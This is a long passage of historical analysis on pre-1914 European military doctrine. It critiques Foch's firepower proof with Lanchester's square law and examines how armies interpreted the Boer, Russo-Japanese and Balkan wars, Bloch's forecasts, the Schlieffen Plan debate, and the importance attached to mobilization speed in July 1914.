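Something like this may have happened to Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, whose ideas Joffre and his allies used against General Michel. In *Deux conférences faites aux officiers de l'État-major de l'armée, février 1911*, Grandmaison (1911) lectured staff officers on security, meaning protection against surprise, and on how to bring large units into battle. He had been a favourite pupil of Foch and went further than his teacher. He believed a fast and violent attack gave an army much of the security it needed, because an enemy busy defending himself has little chance to surprise it.

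That advice is at least arguable for a corps or an army, for much the same reasons that Bernhardi gave, but it is terrible for a company of infantry facing rifles across a field. Grandmaison's defenders say that he was discussing large formations and that others misapplied his lectures to small ones. But in his earlier book on infantry tactics he seemed to dismiss attacks that didn't end with the bayonet, which weakens this defence. He died in action in February 1915, which made him easy to blame.

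### Foch's proof

Foch, unlike Bernhardi, claimed that better firearms helped the attacker even in the firefight. He told his students that "nothing is easier" than to prove this mathematically. He imagined two battalions attacking one, 2,000 men against 1,000, and counted the bullets each side would fire in a minute. The last row below is not in his lecture.

| Bullets fired in one minute | At 1 shot per man | At 10 shots per man |
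| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 attackers | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 defenders | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Surplus for the attack | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio of attackers' to defenders' bullets | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Foch concluded from the growing surplus that the attacker's material advantage rises quickly as rifles improve, and that his moral advantage rises even faster. Van Evera, who calls the argument mistaken, presents it as a claim about machine guns. Foch's calculation was only about rifles, although he said it applied to any improvement in firearms.

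The surplus grows only because each man now fires more bullets per minute. Foch could have got the same 10,000 by keeping the old rifles and counting for ten minutes. The attackers fire two bullets for each one they receive in both cases, so faster rifles have not improved their position relative to the defenders. The surplus would also go to whichever side had the 2,000 men, whether it was attacking or defending.

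The proof also leaves out cover and movement. It assumes that both sides stand in the open and fire at the same rate from the first minute, when in practice one side has to cross the ground between them and the other can lie in a trench. Foch made the same mistake he had criticized in his predecessors, who set awkward variables equal on both sides and then forgot about them. He did add that the attackers would have to be more careful as they advanced, but said they would still have superior fire in the end.

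### Putting the approach back in

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the 2,000 attackers need ten minutes to cross open ground and cannot fire on the way. Suppose also that 1% of the defenders' shots hit someone, and that each hit puts a different man out of action. The attackers' losses are then

1,000 defenders × shots per minute × 10 minutes × 0.01.

At one shot a minute, the attackers lose 100 men and 1,900 arrive. At ten shots a minute, they lose 1,000, so only 1,000 arrive and their numerical advantage is gone before they fire a shot. The faster rifle therefore helps the defender, the opposite of what Foch concluded.

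The result depends heavily on the hit rate. If shellfire keeps the defenders' heads down and only 0.2% of their shots hit, the attackers lose 200 men at the faster rate of fire and arrive with 1,800. An attack might well succeed with losses that low, which is why serious tacticians cared about artillery support.

A second calculation covers what happens once both sides are shooting. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1914, after the war had begun, and it became known as the square law. Let *A* be the number of attackers and *D* the number of defenders still fighting. Each attacker puts *α* defenders out of action per minute, and each defender puts out *δ* attackers. The two forces then shrink at the rates

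d*A*/d*t* = −*δD* and d*D*/d*t* = −*αA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *αA*² − *δD*² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, the defenders run out first. The attackers therefore win when *αA*² is greater than *δD*², or

*δ*/*α* < (*A*/*D*)².

With 2,000 attackers against 1,000 defenders, the right-hand side is 4, so the attackers win only if each defender is less than four times as effective as each attacker. The next table combines this with the losses from the approach.

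| Effectiveness of one defender compared with one attacker | Attackers left if all 2,000 arrive | If 1,900 arrive (1 shot a minute) | If 1,000 arrive (10 shots a minute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1,732 | 1,616 | None; both sides wiped out |
| 2 times | 1,414 | 1,269 | Defenders win |
| 3 times | 1,000 | 781 | Defenders win |
| 4 times | None; both sides wiped out | Defenders win | Defenders win |

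Foch was right that numbers count for more than a simple ratio suggests. Twice as many men can overcome opponents who are individually almost four times as effective, so his tactic of massing troops at one point was sound in that respect. But multiplying everyone's rate of fire by ten multiplies *α* and *δ* equally, so the result is the same and the fight ends in a tenth of the time.

A difference between the two sides does change the result, and cover creates a large one. If a trench makes each defender four times as hard to hit as a man in the open, the attackers' two-to-one superiority is only enough for mutual destruction. In general, an attacker needs a superiority equal to the square root of *δ*/*α*, so against defenders who are nine times as effective he needs three men to one. This is one rough way to answer Sagan's question of how large a superiority an attacker needed in a given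 place.

Lanchester's law is itself very simplified. It assumes that every man can see a target, and it ignores reinforcements and artillery. It also assumes that both sides fight to the last man, which Foch would have found absurd. But adding morale does not obviously make Foch's proof work. Attackers who have just seen half their number fall on the way across are more likely to break than men who have been firing from a trench.

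### What Foch conceded later

By the third French edition of *Des principes de la guerre*, Foch (1911) knew about most of the missing variables. He wrote in the preface that defenders now dug in and hid, that the battlefield began 5,000 or 6,000 metres from the enemy's position, and that attacking troops suffered badly over that distance. He also had a better argument, that because modern weapons let a few men hold a long front, a general could save troops there and mass them for an attack elsewhere, usually on a wing. This is close to Bernhardi's view. Foch admitted that defenders could parry such moves more easily than before, but he insisted that the guiding principles of war had not changed, and the old proof remained on page 31.

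He went further in his foreword of September 1918, writing that machine guns and barbed wire had made trenches so strong that the offensive was powerless for a time, until attackers had far more artillery and then tanks. He asked how anyone could expect a book from 1903 to contain precise rules for so new an art.

### Echevarria's defence of the doctrine

In *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002), the American military historian Antulio Echevarria rejects the usual view that these officers turned to an irrational cult because they could not face modern firepower. He argues that they had a compelling military reason to put new emphasis on the offensive spirit, particularly after the Russo-Japanese War. In his account, the so-called cult aimed "to make man worthy of machine". Its central claim was that soldiers had to become strong enough to complement the new weapons, and its supporters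 did not think that spirit alone could defeat those weapons.

Echevarria (1998) reports in *Tomorrow's Army* that military writers knew rifles and quick-firing guns had created a deadly zone 1,000 metres deep or more. Many thought it would rule out attacks over open ground, and some predicted battles like sieges. They saw crossing this zone as the great tactical problem of the day. Unless it was solved, they expected wars of attrition with no decisive victory, which professional soldiers found unacceptable.

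Their usual answer was fire superiority. Under the drill regulations of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, infantry were to advance in small, loose groups, making short rushes from cover to cover. Every available rifle and gun would then concentrate its fire on the decisive point before the final assault. In terms of the earlier sums, the aim was to cut the defenders' hit rate during the approach and to lower *δ*/*α* in the firefight. Morale mattered in practice because men scattered beyond the reach of an officer's voice have to keep going largely by themselves. Echevarria also reads the stress on morale as a counterweight to the period's enthusiasm for technical solutions.

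This shows that the officers did not simply ignore modern weapons. Bernhardi certainly considered them, and by 1911 Foch did too. It also makes the British regulations seem less odd, because someone can believe that modern conditions demand more courage without believing that courage protects soldiers from gunfire.

Foch reprinted his proof alongside a preface that described the deadly zone, although an officer who understood the zone had all the more reason to see that the arithmetic was wrong. The tacticians believed that fire superiority would be enough to avoid stalemate, which Echevarria calls logical but erroneous. Because of this belief, they did too little to prepare for a defence arranged in several lines or for exploiting a breakthrough.

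*After Clausewitz*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of Echevarria's book on German military thinkers, attributes the slaughter of the First World War more to uneven training and young officers' lack of interest in theory than to the theories themselves. This fits poorly with the 1998 article. If fire superiority could not prevent a stalemate, better training would have saved lives in the early battles but would probably not have restored decisive victory.

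The French evidence suggests that training mattered a great deal. Theatrum Belli finds little difference between the French and German infantry regulations, both of which praised the attack and described the destructive power of modern weapons. But Germany had 22 camps large enough for an army corps to manoeuvre in, while France had four. All German units spent at least three weeks a year in camp, compared with about a third of French regiments.

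French officers also heard something different from what their regulations required. The 1913 regulations were fairly moderate, but their introduction described battles as above all "moral struggles" that went to the side with the stronger will, even if it had suffered more losses. War came before the army could absorb the rest of the regulations. In a 1911 lecture, Castelnau had complained that what staff-college teachers and military authors were preaching differed from official doctrine. He had also compared battalions advancing in the open at the end of the 1909 manoeuvres to a riding display. The essay clearly favours Castelnau, but his complaint shows that a French general could see the danger before the war.

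If Echevarria is right, the armies' most important shared mistake was an assumption about fire superiority that well-informed people had reached by reasoning. Alliances can't fully explain it, since the American regulations contained it too and the United States had no exposed ally in Europe. It was also hard to check in peacetime because, as Echevarria notes, the armies held no large manoeuvres with live ammunition. Unless they fought a war themselves, officers had to judge the assumption mainly from reports of other people's wars.

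## How armies read the wars fought between 1899 and 1913

In the fifteen years before 1914, European officers could read reports on wars in South Africa and Manchuria and two in the Balkans, all fought with magazine rifles and smokeless powder. Every great power sent observers to Manchuria. HistoryNet calls it "laughable" to suppose that the generals of 1914 had missed what happened there, because their staffs studied the reports in great detail. It is harder to explain why officers who had read about trenches, barbed wire and machine guns mostly went on believing in the attack.

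### South Africa

On 18 February 1900 British infantry attacked a Boer force that had dug into the river banks at Paardeberg. The British lost about 1,270 men in a day and never got into the position. They then surrounded the Boers and shelled them, and about 4,000 surrendered nine days later. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, the Boers had lost only 179 men. They had hidden their winding trenches with brushwood, and their shelters had openings like the neck of a bottle, so a shell could get in only by luck.

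Defenders were not safe without cover. At Spion Kop the month before, British troops had taken a hilltop too rocky to dig into and lost about 1,500 men killed, wounded or captured trying to hold it.

The Boer War badly shook the British army's confidence, as Towle explains in *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War*. If amateur farmers could hold it off, the army would have to improve dramatically before it faced a European enemy. It began to spread its infantry out more, which some soldiers thought was the wrong lesson. The Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901) relays a critic's complaint that British troops never won a decisive victory because they had taken to seeking cover and avoiding losses. He argued that men "must be taught to bear" losses.

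Officers elsewhere found it easier to dismiss the war. *War Notes from London*, a newspaper column of the time, reports that a German general argued in the *Deutsche Revue* that the war had taught soldiers practically nothing new, and adds that plenty of soldiers in England agreed. According to Cosson, French officers debated whether it was a small colonial war or a sign that rifle fire would soon drive exposed infantry and artillery from the battlefield.

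Those who doubted that the Boer War applied to Europe had a point, because the Boers were mounted, shot unusually well and fought over huge empty spaces. But an anonymous military critic in The Spectator (1901) thought the war had shown how well an almost untrained people could defend itself if it could move and shoot. European conscripts behind a parapet might do the same. The evidence could mean that defence had become very strong or that the British army was poor, and the second explanation was obviously tempting to officers in Berlin or Paris.

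British cavalrymen even borrowed their teaching from abroad. Erskine Childers complained in *German Influence on British Cavalry* that there was no standard modern book in English on cavalry by a cavalryman, and that the British relied on German texts instead. Yet the British, unlike the German writers, had recently fought on horseback against magazine rifles.

### Bloch's forecast

The best-known attempt to work out what the new weapons meant came from a civilian, Ivan Bloch (also known as Jan or Jean de Bloch), a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune from Russian railways. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), he read all the military literature he could get, consulted staff officers from several armies and tested firearms on training grounds at his own expense. He published the results in six volumes in the late 1890s.

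Bloch argued that smokeless magazine rifles and better artillery had made the last few hundred yards before an enemy position almost impossible to cross. Soldiers would therefore dig in, and would need a spade as much as a rifle. Armies would be too large, and Europe's frontiers too heavily fortified, for either side to outflank the other. After terrible early losses, neither side would be able to win decisively, and the war would become a contest of endurance ending in hunger, bankruptcy and revolution. Bloch concluded that a great war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide".

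One of Bloch's estimates shows how much his conclusions depended on his assumptions. He thought 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards. If the crossing takes three minutes and each defender fires ten shots a minute, the defenders fire 3,000 shots, so about 11% must hit. At a hit rate of 1%, they would stop only 30 men. Bloch also believed attackers needed to outnumber defenders by at least eight to one. Under Lanchester's square law, that would make each defender 64 times as effective as each attacker.

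British officers discussed Bloch's ideas at the Royal United Service Institution in London in June 1901. The lecture was so long that the discussion took two more meetings. History Today quotes several of the replies. Colonel Downing of the artillery said that guns that hit nobody could still support an attack by keeping down the defenders' fire. The chairman, Major General Maurice, thought that shutting up the enemy "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them. Colonel Graves protested that Bloch had "simply wiped the floor with us cavalry", and Major General Webber attacked Bloch's pacifism.

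Downing and Maurice's argument was serious, because shellfire would lower the hit rate on which the estimate of 336 men depends. Bloch had not foreseen the indirect fire of heavy artillery, in which gunners shell targets they cannot see. Many artillerymen ignored his warnings for that reason, but heavy guns did not restore quick victories.

The historian Hans Delbrück reviewed Bloch's book in Germany. Herrmann (2016), in *The Great War*, reports that Delbrück found it amateurish and badly organized, but agreed with Bloch that generals had no idea what the next battle would be like. Delbrück wrote that professors at the war academies contradicted one another. He also objected that even if Bloch had shown that large battles were futile, he had not shown that war was, because states could go back to the methods of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries and gradually wear each other down.

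Bloch was right about the trenches, the deadlock, the hunger and the revolutions, in which three empires collapsed. His largest mistake was to think that governments would foresee all this and avoid war. He also expected soldiers to abandon frontal attacks for good after one or two disasters, but they kept making them for four years. Some of his figures for losses were impossible. He reasoned that armies had lost 9% of their strength in 1870 and that weapons had since become forty times as effective, which implied losses of 360%. He admitted that this was absurd as a forecast, but took it to show that armies could now destroy forces many times larger than any they could field. In practice, men under fire spread out and take cover, as Bloch himself had predicted.

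Bloch's conclusion that war had become impossible probably made his premises easier to reject. Soldiers knew that governments could still go to war, and Admiral Fremantle pointed out that huge casualties had never stopped them before. An officer who agreed with Fremantle could feel that he had answered Bloch, although the deadlock Bloch predicted did not depend on war being impossible. Bloch attributed the resistance to military training, which he calls "antagonistic to original thought" in *The Experts in War*, a newspaper extract from one of his articles.

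### What the observers saw in Manchuria

Three years after the London meetings, Russia and Japan fought a war that tested many of these arguments. In August 1904 Japanese infantry tried to storm Port Arthur, the fortified Russian naval base. They lost about 15,000 men in six days, roughly five times as many as the Russians, and captured only a few outlying positions.

The British sent some very senior officers to observe the Russo-Japanese War. Sir Ian Hamilton and Sir William Nicholson went to the Japanese side, and Sir Montagu Gerard and Colonel Waters to the Russian. Towle describes both pairs as rivals. The British hoped for special treatment as Japan's allies, but the Japanese kept observers waiting and told them little. Stewart Lone suggests in the same collection, *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War*, that the Japanese may have been hiding how weak and uncertain their own commanders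 were, though an outsider could easily mistake their silence for confidence.

French observers rarely got to see combat either. Even so, Cosson shows that they and their colleagues sent home a recognizable picture of modern war. They described battlefields that looked empty because everyone was hidden, fighting that went on day and night for a week, ammunition shortages, poor cavalry performance and indecisive battles. The French general staff compiled sixteen notes of lessons between December 1905 and March 1907, according to Tachikawa's *フランスから見た日露戦争* ("The Russo-Japanese War Seen from France").

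The armies read this material in different ways. Stein explains that many German officers thought the Japanese victory confirmed their belief in the offensive, despite the losses. In Britain, Captain E. Nash wrote in the *Journal of the Royal Artillery* in 1906 that after the war in South Africa people had called frontal attacks impossible, but "in this latest war, the offensive has always succeeded". Cosson finds that the reports at first weakened French officers' confidence in a short, mobile war, then helped push the army towards all-out attack, which seemed a way to escape the trenches.

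The Russians had lost to Japan, and most of the changes Sergeev lists concerned organization and deployment. They created a State Defence Council, held regular manoeuvres for reservists and moved 128 infantry battalions from the border regions to the interior. The defeat may also help explain their short-lived defensive plan of 1910.

### Costly, but it worked

The Japanese attacked, lost heavily and won, and the most important inference other armies drew was that attacking worked despite the losses. On this view, a modern army needed soldiers who could bear such losses, and long casualty lists did not count against the doctrine. They even seemed to show how much a determined nation could endure.

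Nash was right to reject any claim, after South Africa, that infantry could never again take a defended position. But the evidence from individual battles is less clear. The losses below are rounded, and historians' counts differ.

| Battle | Who attacked | Approximate losses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port Arthur, first general assault, August 1904 | Japan | Japan 15,000; Russia 3,000 | Assault failed |
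| Liaoyang, August–September 1904 | Japan | Japan 23,000; Russia 19,000 | Russians withdrew, fearing for their flank |
| Sha-ho, October 1904 | Russia, then Japan | Russia 41,000; Japan 20,000 | Russian offensive failed |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | Japan | Japan 75,000; Russia 90,000, including many prisoners | Russians withdrew to escape encirclement |

The Russians also took the offensive, and on the Sha-ho they lost about twice as many men as the Japanese and gained nothing of value. Nash's claim that the offensive "always succeeded" is plausible only if one ignores the losing side's attacks.

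Japan's successes also had other explanations. In Towle's account, the Japanese broke into Port Arthur by destroying its defences with heavy artillery, and drove the Russians from Liaoyang and Mukden with large turning movements. Russian infantry often shot badly and sometimes opened fire too late. Their commander, Aleksei Kuropatkin, retreated from positions his troops were still holding. Reinforcements had to come thousands of kilometres along a mostly single-track railway, and by 1905 the Russian government faced a revolution at home. Russia could also give up Manchuria, which was Chinese territory, in a way that France could hardly give up its own eastern provinces.

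A victory is weak evidence for a doctrine if rival explanations also predict it. Suppose an officer starts out evenly divided between two ideas, that infantry spirit won the Japanese their battles, or that heavy guns and open flanks did. Suppose also that he would expect Japan to win with probability 0.8 on the first idea and 0.7 on the second. By Bayes' rule, the news that Japan has won should raise his confidence in spirit from 50% only to

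0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

The failed Japanese assault on Port Arthur in August 1904 should have weakened an officer's belief that spirit decided attacks. The infantry were brave, but they did not yet have the 28-centimetre howitzers that later battered the forts. If an officer thought the assault had a 20% chance of failing if spirit was decisive and an 80% chance if heavy artillery was, the failure should have lowered his confidence in spirit from 50% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but any officer who found the failure more surprising on one view than on the other should have changed his mind to some extent.

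Officers who wanted to keep the doctrine could always explain a failure away. They could say that Port Arthur was a fortress and so proved nothing about battles in the open, or that the Russians lost on the Sha-ho because their generals were timid. Towle describes similar reasoning about cavalry. Russian and Japanese horsemen mostly fought dismounted with carbines, and most military observers blamed poor cavalry or unsuitable ground, not the weapons that made charges suicidal. Each explanation is reasonable, but an officer who accepted all of them could not count any result as evidence against the doctrine.

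The general staffs could have used troop density to estimate whether the turning movements that won the battles in Manchuria would work in western Europe. At Mukden, roughly 300,000 Russians held a front of about 145 kilometres, or some 2,000 men per kilometre, and the Japanese could still get round the end. At the same density, the 1.3 million men France had promised to field against Germany would fill 650 kilometres, more than twice the length of the Franco-German frontier. Turning movements would therefore be much harder than in Manchuria. Going through Belgium would lengthen the front, though not necessarily by enough to leave a flank open.

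Bloch had already said that a European war would have no flanks. But according to the historian Chris Bellamy, cited in History Today, pre-war field regulations described frontal assaults on prepared positions as unlikely to succeed and instructed commanders to seek a decision on the flanks instead. The regulations reflected quite a good understanding of individual battles in Manchuria, but less thought about what would happen if every army needed a flank and none was available.

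It is easy to judge the observers unfairly. An article from the Austrian armed forces (Bundesheer) holds that the Russo-Japanese War had shown defence to be superior, but that the observers could not have drawn this conclusion themselves, because doing so required an analysis staff at the top of the military hierarchy. Scholars whom Gerhard Krebs reviews in *World War Zero?* treat the war as a forerunner of the Western Front, but they know how the First World War went.

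The rival staffs also had only one such war to study. Five sets of reports from Mukden all described the same battle, in which the defence was incompetent and one flank was open.

### The Balkan Wars

The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 came closer to a fair test. In October 1912 the Bulgarian army attacked the Ottomans in open country in Thrace and won two quick victories. The Ottomans fell back to the Çatalca lines, which ran from sea to sea across the peninsula west of Constantinople. The Bulgarians attacked there on 17 and 18 November and lost about 12,000 men without breaking through.

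These attackers had high morale and good guns, but no flank to go round, and they failed. Cholera and exhaustion had weakened them, so the result was not conclusive either. Still, the attack was a very close example for any officer who wanted to know what would happen when a confident army met a continuous defended front.

Observers paid more attention to other things. Cosson says they reported on the mobility and deadliness of the fighting, the reliability of the French-made guns, and how decisive artillery could be with enough ammunition. The French could take this as approval of their own equipment, especially since the Ottomans had German guns. The explanation from Colmar von der Goltz likewise suited Germany. He had spent years reforming the Ottoman army, and he blamed its defeat mainly on conditions in Turkey and not on the methods he had taught.

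The news also came only after the French army had turned to a doctrine of all-out attack. France adopted a 105-millimetre gun in 1913, but few of these guns had reached the troops when war broke out.

### What armies changed

The armies did adapt. After the war in Manchuria, the Germans greatly expanded their field army's heavy artillery to deal with strong defensive positions. By 1914 each regular German corps had sixteen 15-centimetre howitzers, which could drop shells into a trench from above, while a French corps had none. Stein also sees the German infantry regulations of 1906 as a response to the new conditions. They gave junior officers more freedom and let attacking troops dig in to hold the ground they gained. This fits Echevarria's picture of officers who took modern firepower seriously.

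French officers trusted the 75-millimetre field gun of 1897. It could fire fifteen rounds a minute, and a four-gun battery could put 24 to 32 shells onto a target in a sudden burst. It was very effective against troops in the open, but its flat trajectory made it much less useful against men in trenches. Cosson thinks the gun gave French infantry "a sort of permit to insane boldness". The French and German armies had both concluded that infantry needed more artillery support, but the German army had bought guns better suited to the battles that observers had described in Manchuria.

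Armies therefore learned selectively from these wars. Officers readily accepted evidence about how to attack better, such as the value of howitzers, and looser formations also gained acceptance. They were much slower to accept evidence that even well-executed attacks might not be decisive. Armies know how to introduce a new gun or drill, but acting on this evidence would have meant rewriting their war plans.

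Selective reading is not always a mistake. The British naval observer Captain Pakenham reported that Japanese ships shot better once each gun aimed for itself. Admiral Fisher, the First Sea Lord, rejected this but used Pakenham's evidence that future battles would take place at long range. Towle considers Fisher right on both points. Fisher decided what to discard using some theory of gunnery, which turned out to be a good one. Army officers did much the same thing with a worse theory.

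### The dissenters

Some officers questioned the attack itself. The French captain Émile Mayer asked in an artillery handbook of 1890 whether the advantage was now passing to the defence. Colonel Auguste Grouard wanted France to let the enemy move first, then counter-attack in strength at a well-chosen point. Neither man had much influence on the plans. Mayer never rose above lieutenant-colonel, partly because he had publicly sided with Dreyfus. General Michel lost his command after proposing a more defensive plan.

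French officers could still express unusual views. The staff college gave a platform to both Pétain's cautious tactics and Foch's theories, though Cosson calls the result a misleading showcase of what the army thought. In the regiments, an officer's convictions had to "find common ground" with those of his direct superior, so open debate among a few theorists did little to change what most soldiers learned.

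British officers disagreed about how far apart infantry should spread. Four observers, two with each army in Manchuria, reported that both sides had adopted more extended formations. Conservative officers replied that the Japanese had won through immense courage and turning movements. Their view prevailed as the war receded, and British tactics became more conservative. The conservatives were partly right about Manchuria, since the Japanese did use turning movements. But they had no good reason to expect room for such movements in a European war, and close formations would be deadly without that room.

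Gerard, one of the four, saw more clearly than most of his colleagues where warfare was heading. He died during the campaign, and the War Office never printed his reports, though it published those of the other British officers. Towle doubts that more accurate reports would have changed much, because the parts of the army with the most to lose would have angrily rejected them.

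## Mobilization schedules and the belief that days would decide

Officers who read the reports from Manchuria and still believed in the attack had good reason to worry about even short delays in mobilization. If an attacker could win a war in a few weeks, an army that was ready two days late might never recover. The staffs of the four large continental powers all reasoned more or less like this, and their war plans depended on it. Part of what they believed about time was true however strong the defence was, because railways limited what armies could do, but the rest depended on attacks working as well as they expected.

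### What each staff assumed about speed

German planners needed France to collapse quickly and Russia to arrive late. Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum, as Stein describes it, aimed to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization began and then move the troops east. The younger Moltke also put France first, because the Russians could retreat into their vast interior and drag a war out indefinitely. General Bruno von Mudra wrote to him in November 1911 that Germany had to beat France before strong Russian forces crossed the Oder, the last large river before Berlin. Annika Mombauer quotes this letter in her chapter of *The Schlieffen Plan*, edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross (2014).

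The forty days dated from a time when defeat and revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910, German intelligence officers could see that Russia was able to mobilize faster. The staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much chance of winning. Sergeev gives several estimates from the period, most of them Russian.

| Army | Who made the estimate | Days to mobilize |
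| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, 1906 | German intelligence | 30 |
| Russia, 1911 | Russian general staff | 16–18 |
| Russia, 1913 | Russian general staff | 13–15 |
| Russian troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan, 1913 | Russian general staff | 40, including the journey |
| Germany, against Russia | Russian general staff | 12 |
| Austria-Hungary | Russian general staff | 16 |

By the 1913 figures, most of the Russian army would be ready one to three days after the German army and slightly before the Austrian. By the German estimate of 1906, it would have been eighteen days behind Germany. The comparison is rough because the two staffs may have counted different things, but the gap had clearly narrowed. As the armies' completion dates drew closer together, a single day could more easily change which army finished first.

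Troops from Russia's distant provinces still needed forty days to assemble, and under the 1912 schedule the frontier armies would attack before general mobilization was complete. Danilov expected to have about sixty days while Germany's main forces marched on Paris. The Russian and German staffs therefore agreed that Germany would attack France first, but their estimates of how long this would take differed by about three weeks.

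The French plan of 1914, Plan XVII, settled where the armies would assemble but left their next moves open. Joffre later said that he had no preconceived idea beyond "a full determination to take the offensive with all my forces assembled", as Van Evera quotes him. Such an attack depended on the last trains arriving on time. In an essay for H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg compares French strategy with Germany's emphasis on rapid attack and finds that it was also very offensive from 1912 on. The French repeatedly asked the Russians to strike from Poland towards Berlin in the first weeks of a war, but no Russian plan included this.

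Austro-Hungarian planners had relied since the 1880s on deploying before the Russians. Kronenbitter explains that new Russian railways had almost removed this head start by 1912. Colonel Alfred Redl, one of their own officers, who sold secrets to Russia, had also wrecked the spy network that might have told them how far Russian preparations had advanced. Conrad and Moltke had only loose agreements on how their armies would work together, and Trachtenberg calls the lack of coordination "astounding".

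Each staff therefore relied on its ally's speed as well as its own. Germany needed Austria-Hungary to keep the Russians engaged for six weeks, and Austria-Hungary needed Germany to win in the west within that time. France and Russia depended on each other in much the same way. If any of them started late, it would endanger its ally as well as itself.

### The dispute over the Schlieffen Plan

Terence Zuber, an American historian and former army major, has argued since 1999 that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. In his account, German staff officers invented it after the war to excuse their failures. He points out that Schlieffen did not have enough troops for the campaign in the 1905 memorandum, and that Schlieffen's daughters kept the document in a drawer, not in a safe at the General Staff. Zuber thinks Schlieffen preferred to let the enemy attack first and then counter-attack.

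Zuber debated his critics at a conference in Potsdam in 2004, and the collection edited by Ehlert and colleagues came from that conference. One of the editors, Gerhard Gross, used papers that Zuber had overlooked. They included copies of maps from Schlieffen's last staff ride, an exercise in which officers worked through an imaginary campaign. Schlieffen had tried sweeps both east and west of Paris.

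The editors also cite remarks made during the war, before anyone had a reason to create a post-war legend. On 10 September 1914, after the German advance had failed, the Prussian war minister Erich von Falkenhayn wrote in his diary that Schlieffen's notes had run out, "and so have the wits of Moltke".

Gross agrees with Zuber that the memorandum was guidance for Schlieffen's successor, not a finished operational plan. The editors credit Zuber with prompting a search that turned up new documents, but they conclude that it is wrong to call the whole plan a myth. Stein reported in 2021 that much of the profession had rejected Zuber's thesis, and that recent historians call the plan of 1914 the Moltke plan.

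The dispute over what Schlieffen meant in 1905 has limited bearing on the question of speed, because Mombauer can show Moltke's intentions from his own words. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that Germany would have to attack France through Belgium to get a quick decision.

### What leaders said a delay would cost

During the July 1914 crisis, leaders measured delay in days and sometimes in hours. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany had begun calling up reservists, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed doing the same. Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, said that if Germany fell behind, the Russians would have East and West Prussia at their mercy, and perhaps Posen and Silesia. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of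 the Russian general staff, feared losing the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword".

Van Evera, who collected these statements, also cites a German writer who claimed as early as 1898 that an army could hardly ever make up for a single lost day.

Joffre was unusual in putting a number on the loss, ten to twelve miles for each day's delay. That is a little less than infantry can march in a day, so he was in effect assuming that the Germans would use each day's lead to advance unopposed. With a two-day delay, France would have lost up to 24 miles. Metz, which was then German, is about 175 miles from Paris, so the loss would have been painful but not fatal, provided the French could stop the Germans afterwards. Yet President Raymond Poincaré reported that Joffre feared "an irreparable state of inferiority", which would follow only if the side that was behind could not hold a line anywhere.

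Conrad worried more specifically that the Russians might attack his troops in Galicia while they were still assembling. Soldiers getting off trains without their guns or supplies are easy to beat, even when defenders generally have the advantage.

Falkenhayn was more relaxed, and thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary because its mobilization "will still be completed more quickly than theirs". On the Russian staff's figures, a German army that started three days late would be ready on day 15, the same day as the slowest estimate for most of the Russian army and long before the troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan. He was therefore roughly right, though the margin was small. But he argued for moving first at other points in the crisis, so his calm is weak evidence that he held a different theory of war.

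Most of these men were pressing a hesitant government for a decision, so they had an obvious reason to make waiting sound as dangerous as possible. But the German writer of 1898 was not trying to persuade anyone in a crisis. Most of the men probably believed the general point, even if they exaggerated the details.

### How long a mobilization could stay secret

A lead in mobilization is worth most when the enemy is slow to notice it. Russian officers had reason to worry, because Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia during the Balkan crisis of 1912 without Russian intelligence detecting it. The French had a German planning document that mentioned "quiet measures" before mobilization, and in July 1914 Joffre believed that Germany was already taking them. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped that Russia could mobilize secretly too. According to the historian Luigi Albertini,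 Sazonov had not realized that the army would have to call up its reservists with public posters.

Van Evera estimates that in July 1914 rivals detected signs of most major secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one to two days. He concludes that a government could gain two to four days at most by moving first.

The second range is double the first, apparently because it compares moving first with letting the enemy move first. A government that moves first is one or two days ahead instead of one or two days behind. That is a difference of two to four days, but neither army is ever more than about two days ahead of the other.

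Van Evera's own cases suggest that 6 to 18 hours is about right for the first rumours and too short for firm knowledge.

| Secret measure | When it began | First signs in Berlin | Firm conclusion in Berlin | Van Evera's estimate of the lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian preliminary measures | Between the afternoon of 25 July and early on 26 July | Early on 26 July | 4 p.m. on 27 July | One and a half to two days |
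| Russian general mobilization | Evening of 30 July | Late on 30 July | 11.45 a.m. on 31 July | About 20 hours |
| French preliminary measures | 25 July, with additions on 26 and 27 July | Unclear | Not yet on 28 July | Roughly two days |

The French case fits least well. If the measures of 25 July were still largely unnoticed on the 28th, the lag for the earliest ones was closer to three days than two.

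Van Evera took many of these times from Trumpener's (1976) study of the German army's intelligence service, *War Premeditated?*, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Trumpener also writes that the German staff set up a board on 26 July to assess incoming reports, and that the board produced a summary every afternoon. Agents known as "tension travellers" went into Russia to look for signs of preparation. One came back from Warsaw and reported many troop trains going from Kiev to the Austrian border.

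The board's first summary, on 27 July, wrongly assumed that the military districts of Kiev and Odessa had already received mobilization orders. The mistake came mainly from the German military attaché in St Petersburg. His French counterpart, from the opposing alliance, had reported the same thing to Paris, probably because both were looking at the same preparations. Three days later some officials in Berlin were sceptical when they heard that Russia had ordered general mobilization, although this time the report was true.

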